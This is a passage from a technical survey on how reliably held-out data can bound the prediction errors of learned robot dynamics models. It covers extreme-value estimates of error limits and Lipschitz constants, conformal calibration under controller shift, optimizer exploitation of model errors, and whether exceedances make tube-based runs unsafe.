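Z is the error minus the network's prediction w(x, u), so it is negative wherever the prediction exceeds the error. The algorithm estimates an upper limit φ for Z and uses w(x, u) + φ as the final bound. This bound can be tight where noise is low and loose where it is high, and adding the constant φ corrects the network where its prediction is too low.

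| Robot | Validation transitions | Offset φ | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadrotor, ten state variables | 100,000 | 0.0075 | 100 |
| Crazyflie, a small real quadrotor | 10,800 | 0.0178 | 60 |
| Jackal, a real wheeled robot | about 3,300 | 0.0002 | 24 |

The robots stayed inside their tubes in every run. The guarantee depends on five estimated constants, each at 99% confidence, so together they hold with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. On the Jackal, the planner found no paths across a patch of artificial rough terrain, where the predicted errors were large. When collision checks covered only the planned path and not the tube, 40% of runs hit a barrel.

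The paper describes fitting the generalized extreme-value distribution and then deriving the limit "from the location parameter". Taken literally, this would make μ the limit, but most batch maxima exceed μ. The team presumably meant γ, the location parameter in the reverse Weibull form of their earlier work.

For comparison, estimating L from slopes on the same three robots gave a fitted ξ of 0.62 for the simulated quadrotor, 0.33 for the Crazyflie and 0.16 for the Jackal. A positive ξ means the slopes have no finite upper limit, so L is infinite and the planner can't produce a usable tube.

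A short calculation shows why ξ is positive here. In d dimensions, the chance that two independent points lie within a small distance r of each other is roughly proportional to rᵈ. If noise makes their errors differ by a fixed amount, the chance that the slope between them exceeds a large value s falls as s⁻ᵈ, which is a power-law tail with ξ = 1/d. The Jackal has seven state and input dimensions, so the predicted ξ is 0.14, close to the fitted 0.16. The fitted values for the two quadrotors are well above their predicted values, perhaps because the batches were too small for the limit to apply.

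The positive values are an advantage of the method because they serve as a warning. An engineer who instead took the steepest recorded slope would have got a finite number for all three robots, with no sign that it was meaningless.

### What the failure-free runs prove

If each run fails independently with probability ε, the probability of N runs without a failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, 24 runs without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 12%. The 60 Crazyflie runs rule out rates above 4.9%, and the 100 simulated runs rule out rates above 3.0%.

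However, the runs weren't independent, because the Jackal drove each of eight plans three times, and repeating a plan takes the robot through nearly the same states. If each plan counts as one run, the results rule out failure rates above 31%. The ten rope runs of Chou and colleagues rule out rates above 26%.

The stated 95% confidence is the probability that the estimated constants are correct. The team estimates these constants once per robot, so even thousands of runs on one robot would not test that probability. Testing it would mean repeating the whole procedure on many robots, or many times in a simulation with known limits, and counting how often the estimates are too low. Observing no visible failure on three robots rules out only procedures that fail more than 63% of the time.

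### How far the theorem reaches

Knuth and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that their stated probability is valid only as the batch size approaches infinity. With finite batches, the estimated endpoint can be wrong. Gaussian noise, for example, has no endpoint, but its maxima approach the Gumbel type (ξ = 0) so slowly that the best-fitting ξ for batches of 1,000 residuals is still about −0.08. With enough batches, the algorithm therefore reports a finite endpoint at about seven standard deviations, although none exists. Noise beyond that level is so rare that the mistake would hardly matter in practice.

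Chou and colleagues write that if the true maximum is finite and the batch maxima converge, they must converge to a Weibull distribution. This is not quite right, because the maxima of some distributions with a finite endpoint converge to a Gumbel distribution instead. The tails of these distributions thin out so quickly near the endpoint that it is hard to estimate from the largest values in a sample.

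Passing the goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence that the distribution fits. With few batches, the test rarely rejects a bad fit. The standard test also assumes that the engineer chose the distribution before seeing the data. Fitting the parameters to the same maxima brings the fitted curve closer to the data, so the test passes too often. Knuth and colleagues stress that the p-values in the 2020 paper, between 0.37 and 0.58, are far above 0.05, but a high p-value only means that the data did not clearly conflict with the fitted distribution. The test is also most sensitive in the middle of the distribution, while the bound depends on its upper end.

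The confidence limit has a separate problem, which depends on the number of dimensions. If the error has a smooth peak inside a d-dimensional domain, the fraction of the domain where the error is within a small distance s of its peak value grows like s^(d/2), which corresponds to ξ = −2/d. Adding a multiple of the standard error relies on standard likelihood theory, which holds only for ξ above −1/2. A smooth peak therefore needs more than four dimensions. With four or fewer, the usual interval around the endpoint has no theoretical basis, although statisticians have other intervals for such cases.

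In higher dimensions the standard theory applies, but ξ is close to zero and the endpoint is very sensitive to ξ. The robot arm of Nubert and colleagues has 12 dimensions, so a smooth peak would give ξ = −0.17 and an endpoint 6σ above μ. With about 50 batches, the standard error of ξ is roughly 0.1. Within one standard error of ξ, the endpoint ranges from 3.7σ to 15σ above μ. The two-standard-error interval includes positive values of ξ, for which no endpoint exists.

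### The bump in the constructed example

Suppose again that all 200 held-out states miss the bump. The largest recorded residuals are then spread evenly, with an average gap of about 0.00012, and the largest is typically 0.01988. Adding one average gap to the largest residual gives an estimated endpoint of 0.0200. For evenly spread values, the chance that the endpoint is more than three average gaps above the largest residual is e⁻³, or about 5%, so the 95% upper limit on the endpoint is 0.0202.

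The true endpoint is 0.25, although this estimate looks very precise. The specification passes for any w up to 0.021, so the engineer would approve the unsafe controller and could now cite a confidence level for the endpoint itself.

The theorem's condition holds in this example because the bump rises to its peak in a straight line, so the maxima of very large batches follow a reverse Weibull distribution with an endpoint of 0.25. But a batch of 20 states includes a state on the bump only about 10% of the time, and the theorem gives no minimum batch size. A region that the sample missed has no effect on the fit.

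If exactly one state lands on the bump, the method works better than deleting outliers. Nine of the ten batch maxima would be just below 0.02, and the tenth might be 0.15. Fitting the general distribution to these maxima would almost certainly give a positive ξ, so the engineer would get no finite bound and would have to investigate.

To estimate the true endpoint, the engineer needs batches that nearly all contain states on the bump. In batches of 1,000, an average of five states would fall on the bump, and fewer than 1% of batches would have none. Fifty such batches take 50,000 transitions. By the time the engineer has enough data to extrapolate well in this one-dimensional example, the largest recorded residual would be about 0.249, so extrapolation would add only about 0.001. With more dimensions, the gap between the recorded maximum and the endpoint is usually wider, so a good estimate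 would be more useful, but it is also harder to get.

### Checks against exact Lipschitz constants

Extreme-value estimates are easier to check on neural networks, because a computer can sometimes calculate a network's Lipschitz constant exactly. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how much an image can change before a classifier assigns it to another class. If the chosen class leads another by a margin m, and the margin changes at a rate of at most L, no change to the image smaller than m/L can reverse their order. CLEVER estimates L near the image by sampling gradients in 500 batches of 1,024 and fitting a reverse Weibull distribution to the largest gradient norm in each batch.

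Nearly all the fits passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but some scores were still wrong, as an attack algorithm showed by altering the classification with a change smaller than the score. This happened for up to 25% of images on the large network Inception-v3, although Weng and colleagues note that the scores were too high by only a fairly small amount. On two other large networks, it happened for at most 4%.

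They also tested an older method that uses slopes between pairs of points, as Knuth and colleagues do for robots, and it performed far worse. On one small network for handwritten digits, attacks succeeded with changes averaging 2.0 in size, while the slope estimates implied that changes below 9.6 were harmless. This is probably because the line between two random points in 784 dimensions rarely follows the steepest direction. The effect should be weaker for robots, which have fewer dimensions, but it still makes L too low. Robot engineers can't use gradients instead, because they can't differentiate unknown dynamics.

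Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample uses a staircase function to round each input to one of 255 levels before it reaches the network. The gradient is zero on every step of the staircase, so CLEVER measures no slope at its random samples and rates the network as perfectly robust. Replacing the jumps with steep, narrow ramps gives a function with a finite Lipschitz constant, and if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost always miss them. The ramps play the same role as the bump in the constructed example. Goodfellow adds that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails in this way.

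*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses the network's outputs before the final squashing function, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. It also argues that a large number of random samples is likely to escape a region where the gradient is misleading, and it treats staircase-like layers as a separate case. That separate treatment helps a user who knows that the network contains such a layer, but an engineer with an unknown machine doesn't know where its ramps are.

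*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) measured the errors of such estimates by turning the calculation of L into an optimisation problem that a solver can answer exactly for small networks. On networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, the largest sampled gradient was 42% too low on average and CLEVER was 37% too low, so extrapolation removed only about an eighth of the shortfall. On networks trained on artificial data, the largest sampled gradient was 33% too low and CLEVER was 28% too high.

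In both cases Jordan and Dimakis also found a sound upper bound that was 39% too high. For the digit networks, this bound took about a quarter of a second to calculate, compared with 21 seconds for CLEVER. An engineer who has the function's formula therefore has little reason to use an extreme-value estimate. *LipBaB* (2021), which also computes exact constants, lists CLEVER as a heuristic.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER's estimates with intervals that are guaranteed to contain L, even allowing for rounding errors. On a series of single-input networks, CLEVER was on average only about 1% too low. But at one step in the training of one network it returned 127 when the true constant was 2.45, although its estimates at the neighbouring steps were below 4. An overestimate like this is safe, but the resulting tube would be too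 large to be useful, and only the guaranteed intervals could show that the value was wrong.

The paper also tests a tiny network on a region chosen to contain a sharp change in slope. CLEVER's estimate was 13% too low there. The solver of Jordan and Dimakis is exact in theory, but its result was 87% too low because of rounding errors.

### Estimating a rare level instead of the endpoint

Engineers who study the running time of software face a similar problem. A program that controls brakes must finish before a deadline, and its longest running time depends on its inputs and on the state of the processor. Some engineers derive a sound bound from the program and a model of the processor. Others time many runs, fit an extreme-value distribution, and usually report a time that a run exceeds with some tiny probability, such as one in a billion, instead of an absolute maximum. This second method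 has the same weakness as the robot estimates, because the measured times contain no information about a slow path that the tests never trigger.

Estimating a rare level is a more modest goal than estimating an endpoint, and an engineer could do the same with residuals. If a fraction p₀ of residuals exceeds the threshold t, the fitted tail gives the level that a smaller fraction p exceeds:

w = t + (σₜ/ξ)[(p₀/p)^ξ − 1]

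This level is less sensitive to ξ than the endpoint, and it exists even if the residuals are unbounded. Certifying a one-in-a-million level at 95% confidence without assumptions about the tail requires about three million held-out transitions, while the fitted tail gives an estimate from 10,000. But the engineer has to assume that the tail keeps its shape at levels about a hundred times rarer than anything in the data.

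This assumption fails in the constructed example. When the data miss the bump, one residual in a million would exceed about 0.02 under the fitted tail. The actual share is 0.46%, which is 4,600 times as large.

Extreme-value estimates are still used to study networks, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers CLEVER among the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. For a robot, these estimates are most informative when the engineer has many independent samples from the whole trusted domain and a physical reason to rule out narrow regions of large error. Without such a reason, a finite estimate of the endpoint shows only that the recorded errors appear to level off.

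## Whether the held-out data resemble the states the controller visits

A certificate that w covers 98.5% of future errors holds for single steps from states drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. The states a controlled machine visits are usually distributed differently, because they depend on its starting state and its controller. In the constructed example, fewer than 1 in 200 held-out states have an error above 0.02, but every run starts at 0.7, the tip of the bump, where the error is 0.25.

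The mismatch can arise in four ways. The engineer may have recorded the data with another controller or from other starting states. An optimizer may steer the machine towards states where the model's errors make the predicted result look better than the real one. The held-out transitions may be consecutive steps from a single run, so they aren't independent. The reachable sets may include states that are absent from the data.

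### A different controller

Engineers often record data before the controller exists, for example by applying random inputs. The model can then be accurate on the recordings but inaccurate when the controller runs, even though neither the model nor the machine has changed.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how far coverage falls when the calibration data differ from the test data. They used a published world model that predicts compressed camera images for a real robot arm, and 192 recorded transitions of the arm picking, pushing and folding. From these they drew calibration samples that favoured small movements and test samples that favoured large ones, which the model predicts less well. A bound meant to cover 90% of errors covered 81.6% under a mild shift, 69.0% under a moderate one and 55.0% under a strong one. Their bound was a quantile, but the largest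 held-out error has the same weakness, because recordings with few large movements also contain few of the errors that large movements cause.

### Calibrating on states or on prediction errors

The effect of changing the controller depends on what the engineer calibrates. Huang and colleagues tested this on their simulated linear system with five state variables. Each run starts in a small box and lasts five steps, with inputs between 9.75 and 10.25 and Gaussian disturbances. They fitted a linear model to 100 runs and calibrated on another 100, drawing all starting states and inputs uniformly. They aimed to contain at least 95% of whole runs.

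They compared three kinds of reachable set. For the first, they computed every state the model can reach from the box and enlarged these sets by a bound on the prediction error, which is the difference between a run and the model's prediction from the same starting state and inputs. For the second, they enlarged the same model-based sets only until all but one of the calibration runs fell inside. For the third, they used no model, only boxes around the recorded states, scaled in the same way.

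They then tested each kind on 10,000 new runs under four conditions, and averaged the results over 20 calibration samples:

| Test runs | Prediction error within its bound | Run inside sets calibrated on prediction error | Run inside sets calibrated on states, with model | Run inside sets calibrated on states, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the calibration runs | 98.0% | 100.00% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
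| Starts only at corners of the box | 97.7% | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 98.1% | 100.00% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start and constant extreme input | 97.9% | 100.00% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The last condition used the input that takes the run as far as possible from the central one. Coverage of the sets calibrated on states fell to 66.7% with the model and 11.3% without it, while the sets calibrated on prediction error contained every run.

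The calibration runs almost never start near a corner. A uniform draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of putting all five variables in the outer tenth of their ranges. Sets that only just contain the calibration states therefore leave little margin for runs that start in the corners. The feedback controller hardly affected the model-based sets, so an engineer who tried only that controller would have seen no problem.

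The prediction error has two parts, one from the noise and one from the model. The noise has the same distribution whatever the controller does. The model contributes, at each step,

(A − Ã)x̂ + (B − B̃)u

where A and B are the true matrices of the linear system, Ã and B̃ the fitted ones, x̂ the predicted state and u the input. The controller affects the prediction error only through this term, which vanishes if the model is exact. A state, by contrast, depends directly on where the run started and which inputs it received.

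The drawback of calibrating on prediction error is that the sets have about six times the volume of the others, which in five dimensions makes them about 1.4 times as wide in each direction. One-step residuals have the same advantage under a new controller, but they increase the volume by another factor of 11 because the tube adds a separate worst-case error at each of the five steps.

### Why a poor model loses this advantage

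Huang and colleagues give a correction for an inexact model. If the model's part of the error never exceeds ρ for any permitted starting state and inputs, adding 2ρ to the calibrated bound makes the guarantee valid for every controller. One ρ is needed because the model's error may have offset the noise in the calibration runs, which would make the bound too low. The other covers a new run in which the model's error and the noise add up.

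But ρ is a bound on the model's error over all starting states and inputs, so the correction requires the sound bound that the engineer lacked. Huang and colleagues leave estimating ρ from data to future work.

Their experiment also favours the method. The true system is linear, like the model, and 500 training transitions are plenty for fitting six coefficients per state variable, so nearly all of the prediction error is noise. A neural network model of an arm with friction may have errors much larger than the noise, and these can change with every new controller. The constructed example has no noise, so the whole residual is model error, and calibrating on it gives no protection against a change in the states visited.

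### Assuming a limit on the shift

An engineer who expects a mismatch can allow for it in advance. Hashemi and colleagues assume that the distribution of errors on the real machine differs from that in the simulator by at most τ in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If τ is 0.15, an engineer who wants a bound to cover at least 80% of runs on the real machine must calibrate it to cover 95% in the simulator. If the permitted failure rate is no larger than τ, the method gives no finite bound.

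They tested this by increasing the noise after calibration:

| System | Assumed limit τ | Measured shift | Target | Coverage with the allowance | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 0.15 | 0.1445 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadrotor | 0.25 | 0.2395 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

These percentages are the share of runs whose prediction error stayed within the bound. Even without the allowance, every quadrotor test run stayed inside the reachable sets, because the sets were wide enough to absorb larger errors, but only 56.5% of the oscillator runs stayed inside theirs.

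The allowance works when τ is right, but the experiments give little guidance on how an engineer would find τ. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift with 300,000 simulated runs. Anyone with even 59 independent runs of the real machine could calibrate on those directly. The experiments also kept the controller and starting states the same and changed only the noise, roughly doubling its variance. A new controller can cause a far larger shift. In the constructed example, the first error of every run is 0.25, a value that has probability zero under a uniform draw, so τ is 1 and the method can't guarantee anything.

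### Optimizers that favour the model's mistakes

A planner uses the learned model to predict the outcomes of many input sequences and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. A sequence may rank first because it is good or because model error makes its predicted outcome too favourable, so the choice favours errors that make outcomes look better than they are. Researchers call this model exploitation.

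Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the machine carries out the one with the highest prediction. If the model overrates each plan with probability 0.5%, independently of the others, such errors will be rare in random held-out data. But the plan carried out will be overrated in 99.3% of cases, because a single overrated plan among the 1,000 is enough to displace the accurately rated ones.

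In the 2026 paper *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, a planner learns entirely inside a fixed world model and then has to move a cube with a simulated arm. In failed runs, one model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it. The team ran the trained planner, retrained the model on the resulting data, and then retrained the planner. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The paper does not establish when the planner starts exploiting model errors again after this retraining.

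*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, at least for systems with finitely many states and inputs, a model is almost always exploitable, meaning that it ranks some pair of controllers in the wrong order. Such a pair exists in any set that contains a controller and all slight variations of it, unless the model ranks every pair correctly or rates all the controllers the same. Considering only nearly optimal controllers doesn't remove the problem. The theorem doesn't show that an optimizer will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be serious.

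The paper also limits how far the model's predicted total reward can be from the true total. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.0001 in total variation at every state and input. The predicted total can then be off by at most about 0.01 if the planner looks 10 steps ahead. This limit grows with the square of the horizon, so for 100 steps it is about 1. But it again requires a bound on the model's error at every state and input, which held-out data can't supply.

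Some evidence suggests that the type of optimizer may not matter much. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the model's gradients with planners that sample many plans. For all of them, predicted reward exceeded actual reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps. The paper found no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploits the model more than sampling alone does. But every planner tested uses the model to optimize its plans, so the result doesn't show how much safer an unoptimized plan would be.

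### Consecutive transitions from one run

Robots produce data in runs, where each state depends on the one before. Lee and Matni (2024), in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, point out that samples from one run are neither independent nor exchangeable, so their order matters. A certificate that counts every transition as an independent draw therefore overstates the evidence.

In the constructed example, suppose the engineer records a single run of 10,000 steps that starts at 0 with u = 0. The state soon settles at about −0.093, where the residual is 0.0093. Using the formula for independent draws, the engineer would conclude that at most 0.03% of future errors exceed the largest recorded error. But the engineer has measured the error at essentially one state, and the bound is too low for almost half of the interval.

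Even when a run moves around, its large errors often come in clusters, because the machine stays near a badly modelled state for several steps. Statisticians describe this clustering with the extremal index θ, a number between 0 and 1. According to *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020), the maximum of n dependent values grows like the maximum of θn independent ones, and exceedances of a high level come in clusters of average size 1/θ. If clusters average 20 transitions, 10,000 transitions are equivalent to about 500 independent ones, and the certified level rises from 0.03% to 0.6%.

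Correlation doesn't always have this effect. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) notes that θ is 1 for Gaussian sequences whose correlation decays fast enough. However, an engineer has to estimate θ from the clusters in the recording, and the recording contains no information about a region the run never entered.

Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, show that with n consecutive samples, average coverage can fall short of its target by an amount of order √(t ln n / n). Here t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the system's state barely depends on where it started. Thinning, which keeps only one in every K samples, reduces the order to t/(n ln n) for a suitable K. For n = 10,000 and t = 50, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the possible shortfall from about 21 percentage points to about 0.05.

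Thinning discards data, which matters more for a maximum than for a typical quantile. Keeping every hundredth of 10,000 residuals leaves 100, and even if those are independent, the certified level rises to about 3%. The engineer should still set w to the largest of all 10,000 residuals and use the thinned sample only to calculate the level.

Thinning also can't help if the run never leaves one region. In the run that rests at −0.093, every hundredth state is also −0.093. Lee and Matni describe the usual alternative of starting many runs independently and taking the value at the same time step from each. They also prove guarantees for a single run if the influence of the system's past states fades over time, but these guarantees include an additional error term that they believe is unavoidable without strong assumptions.

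### States in the tube that no data came from

A reachability tool includes every starting state and input that the engineer permits, however unlikely. The robot arm of Nubert and colleagues, for example, has 12 dimensions of state and input. If the engineer sampled them uniformly, on average only one draw in a trillion would fall in the outer tenth of every range, but a tool that verifies the full ranges must still account for those combinations.

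The containment proof uses the error bound only at states on the true trajectory, so it still holds if the model's error exceeds the bound at tube states the machine never reaches. A claim that some fraction of runs stays inside the tube therefore requires data only from states that runs visit.

An engineer who verifies a box of starting states usually wants to claim that every state in it is safe. A certificate about random starts doesn't support that claim if nobody has started the machine from one corner of the box. The certificate would still hold if every run from that corner failed, as long as random starts rarely fall there. An operator who always starts the machine there would then see every run fail.

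### From one step to a whole run

Even when the distributions match, a small failure rate per step adds up. Suppose the machine runs for H steps, and the error exceeds w with probability at most ε at each step. The probability of at least one exceedance is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps:

P(at least one error above w) ≤ Hε

If each step has a probability ε = 0.1% of an error above the bound, up to 10% of runs with H = 100 steps can contain such an error. The 10% limit holds whether or not the steps are independent. If they are independent, the probability is about 9.5%.

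The constructed example reaches this limit. In a run of 100 steps from 0.7, only the first error exceeds 0.02. The state then takes more than 40 steps to drift back to the edge of the bump, where the errors are smaller. The error of a transition picked at random from such runs therefore has a 1% chance of exceeding w. The limit is 100 times 1%, or 100%, and every run does contain an error above w.

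The engineer can avoid multiplying the per-step exceedance probability by the number of steps by treating each run as one sample and recording its largest residual. With 95% confidence, the maximum over 59 independent runs then covers at least 95% of future runs, whatever their length. For runs of 100 steps, this takes 5,900 transitions. Certifying an exceedance probability of 0.05% per step, which gives the same 5% per run, takes 5,990 independent transitions. The amount of data is nearly the same, but whole runs are much easier to collect because the transitions within a run may depend on each other.

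Hashemi and colleagues also use whole runs as samples. Their quadrotor has 12 state variables and each run lasts 100 time steps, so each run has 1,200 errors. An earlier method calibrated each error separately and would have needed at least 24 million samples to guarantee 99.99% coverage. Taking the largest scaled error in each run reduces this number to about 10,000.

### Staying in a trusted domain

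A planner can avoid states that lack data by keeping the machine and its tube inside a trusted domain. The simulated planners without this restriction left their tubes in most runs. The restriction also prevents an optimizer from exploiting model errors far from the data. However, *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, notes that keeping an agent where its model is reliable gives up any improvement that lies beyond the data.

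A trusted domain doesn't ensure that the controller visits states as often as they appear in the recordings. In the constructed example, the state 0.7 lies well inside the sampled interval, typically within 0.01 of a held-out state, so any reasonable trusted domain would include it. Staying within the domain protects against errors in unfamiliar regions, but bounding a narrow spike in error between familiar states requires a limit on how fast the error can change.

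### Reweighting the old data

If the new controller visits the same states as the old one but in different proportions, the engineer can give each held-out transition a weight. Mittal and Gupta write this weight as the product of two ratios:

weight = (how often the state occurs now / in the data) × (how often the controller chooses that input there now / in the data)

Under the strongest shift tested, weighting the held-out errors raised coverage from 55.0% to 91.0% with exact weights and to 90.9% with weights estimated by a classifier. Weighting also reduced precision, because the 500 weighted samples carried about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at five raised that number to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8%.

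The experiment suits the method because both the calibration and the test samples came from the same 192 transitions, so the old data included every state and input that the new distribution could produce. Reweighting can only show that the largest held-out residual covers a smaller fraction of future errors than the unweighted formula gives. It can't raise that residual or supply missing data.

If runs in the constructed example start between 0.69 and 0.71, on average only two of the 200 held-out states fall in that range, and the others have weight zero for the first step. The weighted method needs at least 19 states in the range to give a finite 95% bound, which would take about 1,900 draws. With only two, it returns an infinite bound, which is a useful warning that too few held-out states fall where the runs start.

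On a physical machine, the ratio for the states is also hard to obtain without running the new controller. But an engineer who runs it to record which states it visits also records what happens next, and so gets the new residuals. Reweighting therefore helps most when the starting states stay the same and only the choice of the next input changes.

### Fresh runs of the final controller

The most direct remedy is to collect new data with the final controller, from the starting states it will face in use. In the constructed example, one run is enough because its first transition has an error of 0.25. Independently started runs of a fixed controller are also i.i.d., as the certificates require.

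Fresh data are harder to use if the controller depends on w, as a tube-based planner does. A larger w makes the planner more conservative, so the machine visits different states and the errors change again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles this by enlarging the bound at each update in proportion to the largest change in the controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise adds a margin for how much the new controller can raise the error. Both margins assume a limit on how much a change of controller affects the errors, and the engineer has to justify that limit, as they would a Lipschitz constant.

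Another option is to repeat the calibration until the bound and the controller stop changing. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an existing method of this kind converges under certain conditions but doesn't guarantee coverage after each update.

An engineer who has to verify only one controller can avoid this circularity by fixing both the controller and w before the test. If none of 59 fresh runs contains an error above w, then with 95% confidence, at most 5% of future runs will contain one. If any of the 59 runs does and the engineer changes the controller, the engineer has to repeat the test with new runs.

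These tests happen before anyone has verified the controller, and in the constructed example the first run breaks the safety limit. Where possible, the engineer should move obstacles and people out of the way and run the machine at full speed. Slowing it down would also make the test safer, but slow runs visit different states, where the model's errors differ, so they would bring back the mismatch the test was meant to remove.

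## Whether one error above the bound makes a run unsafe

When an error exceeds w, the containment proof fails at that step, but the machine may still be far from any unsafe state. The tube allows for an error of size w at every step, always in the same direction, and real errors rarely follow this pattern. Defenders of the practice conclude that the tube is larger than it usually needs to be, so a rare error above the bound does little harm. In tests by Huang and colleagues, about 2% of runs had a prediction error above its bound, yet nearly every run stayed inside the reachable sets. A short calculation shows when the defenders are right.

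### How large an error the tube absorbs

Suppose the system shrinks deviations by a factor ρ at each step, as the constructed example does with ρ = 0.9. If the state is a distance e from the centre of the tube and the model's error is d, the next distance is at most ρe + d. The tube settles at the radius R = w/(1 − ρ). The next state therefore stays inside this settled tube if

d ≤ R − ρe

From the centre (e = 0), the tube absorbs a single error of up to w/(1 − ρ), which is ten times w for ρ = 0.9. At the edge (e = R), the right-hand side is exactly w, so the tube absorbs nothing beyond the bound. For w = 0.02, the values are:

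| Errors before the large one | Distance from the centre | Largest error absorbed | Multiple of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Random, spread evenly between −0.02 and 0.02 | typically 0.026 | 0.176 | 8.8 |
| Always 0.01 in the same direction | 0.1 | 0.11 | 5.5 |
| Always 0.02 in the same direction | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 |

The defenders' argument works well when errors are random, because they mostly cancel and the state stays near the centre of the tube. But a learned model's error depends on the state and input, so while the machine stays in one place the error is nearly constant and doesn't cancel. With u = 0, the constructed system comes to rest at −0.093 instead of 0, because the model is always wrong by 0.0093 at that point. The system is then almost halfway from the centre of its tube to the edge. After a further downward error, it stays inside the tube only if the total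 error at that step is at most 0.116.

The factor of ten also depends on ρ. A system that halves its deviations at every step has a tube of radius 2w, so it can absorb an error of at most twice the bound. A system that corrects more slowly can absorb a larger multiple only because its tube is wider, and the whole tube still has to fit within the safety limits.

In the run from 0.7, the tube allows for a rise of 0.2, but the bump raises the state by 0.25, past the limit. If the bump were only 0.2 high, the state would reach 0.9, the edge of the tube, and then drift back. The run would be safe even though the error was ten times the bound.

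Whether a run is safe also depends on where it starts. A run that starts at 0.75 approaches the bump from above and touches only its lower slope. Each time the state enters the bump, a small error pushes it back out. The errors never exceed about 0.022 and the state never rises above 0.75, so this run is safe even if its errors exceed the bound several times.

### Repeated errors and growing deviations

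After absorbing an error of 0.2, the constructed system needs time to recover. On the very next step it can absorb only 0.02. After ten steps without any error it can absorb 0.137, and after 22 steps about 0.18. Unrolling the recursion gives a condition for a whole run that starts at the centre:

|d₀|ρᵏ⁻¹ + |d₁|ρᵏ⁻² + … + |dₖ₋₁| ≤ w/(1 − ρ) for every step k

Old errors count for less than recent ones, and the state stays in the settled tube as long as the weighted total is within R. If equal errors occur in one direction at regular intervals, with none in between, each can be as large as 0.13 when they are ten steps apart, but only 0.08 when they are five steps apart. A machine that stays in a badly modelled region may therefore leave its tube because of errors that would each have been harmless alone.

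When deviations grow, even errors within the bound become dangerous. If the model multiplies deviations by 1.1 at each step, a single error of 0.02 grows to 0.217 after 25 steps, which exceeds the distance of 0.21 between the target and the safety limit. The tube never settles, so the engineer can verify only a limited number of steps.

Feedback can make a deviation shrink instead of grow. If the controller reduces the input by 0.2 times the deviation, the growth factor falls from 1.1 to 0.9. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses such feedback to limit the growth of its tube. The planner reserves part of the input range so that the feedback is available at every state in the tube, but it guarantees nothing outside the tube.

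Suppose the reserve is just large enough for the edge of the tube, a correction of 0.04 at a deviation of 0.2. The controller then can't apply a stronger correction if an error takes the state beyond 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the correction still outweighs the growth, so the state slowly returns. Beyond 0.4, the growth is stronger and the deviation increases at every step. When the state starts at the centre, the controller can therefore recover from a single error of 0.39 but not from one of 0.41, unless it has more input to use.

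### How often and by how much

The defenders' argument depends on a limit on the size of an exceedance, but the order-statistic certificate limits only how often exceedances occur. In the constructed example, 200 draws that miss the bump are enough to certify that at most 1.5% of new residuals exceed the recorded maximum. The certified percentage is no smaller for errors above 0.2, which the tube can't absorb, because the data contain no residuals above 0.02.

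The true share of errors above 0.02 is 0.46%, and the true share above 0.2 is 0.1%. About a fifth of the errors above 0.02 are therefore large enough to push the state out of the tube even from its centre.

An engineer who knows the machine could supply the missing limit. Knowing that no error can exceed ten times w is enough to show that isolated exceedances are harmless near the centre of the tube. This is still a claim about every state, but it may be much easier to justify from motor limits or masses than the claim that no error exceeds w.

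Such a limit also allows a less conservative calculation. Suppose errors normally stay within w, but one error of size D can occur at any time. The state then stays within R + D − w of the centre. With w = 0.02 and D = 0.25, this distance is 0.43. If such errors can recur, but at least 20 steps apart, it is 0.46. Both distances are small enough to keep the state within [−1, 1] in the task of resting near x = 0, which a bound of 0.25 at every step could not guarantee. The calculation still correctly rejects the controller that holds the state at 0.7. But the engineer has to know both D and the minimum spacing, and neither follows from the largest held-out residual.

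### Random and worst-case disturbances on the mountain car

Julian and Kochenderfer used a mountain-car problem to measure how much of a tube's conservatism comes from assuming the worst error at every step. The neural network controller chooses full thrust forwards, full thrust backwards or no thrust. The disturbance adds at most w to the thrust, where full thrust is 1. They compared the reachability proof with simulations under two kinds of disturbance, with 10,000 runs from random starting states for each kind.

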